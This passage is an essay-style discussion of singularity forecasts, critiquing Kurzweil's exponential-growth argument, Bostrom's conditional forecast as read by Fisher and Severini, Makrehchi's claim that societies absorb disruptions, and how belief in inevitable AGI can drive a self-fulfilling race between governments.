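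The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered cases like coal by arguing that although each technology levels off, the next one takes over and climbs more steeply, so technology as a whole grows exponentially. This protects the law from any single failure, but it also removes most of the ways to test it. Researchers can check a claim about costs on dozens of products, but there is only one history of technology as a whole. Kurzweil extended the curve back to the Big Bang by plotting milestones such as the origin of life and the first human tools. People remember more recent milestones than ancient ones, so such a list seems to speed up even if the pace of change does not.

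Fisher and Severini treat the philosopher Nick Bostrom as a weak transformationalist because he made his forecast conditional on present trends continuing and superintelligence being technically possible. This is more careful than an unconditional forecast, but the first condition is the projection in dispute. Fisher and Severini conclude that the disagreement is less about the technology than about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead a forecast should look, and what course technological change takes in the long run. They think the strong position needs substantial argument to support it.

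That burden falls on anyone who says that history settles the matter, including those who find it reassuring. Makrehchi lists seven great disruptions, from the invention of writing to the internet, and concludes that none was a true singularity because societies eventually absorbed them all. One of the seven is the exchange of people, crops and diseases after Columbus's voyages, during which most of the population of the Americas died. The institutions that absorbed that change were mainly the conquerors'. The claim that societies eventually absorb disruptions fits such cases only if the societies that did not survive are left out.

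Fisher and Severini also warn that belief in a transformation helps bring it about. If a government thinks AGI is inevitable and that the first country to build it will dominate the rest, it has reason to hurry and little reason to agree to limits. Its rivals see this and hurry too. The rapid progress that follows seems to confirm the forecast that helped cause it. Henry Adams's forecasts could not affect the coal seams, but ministers and investors set budgets by forecasts about AI.
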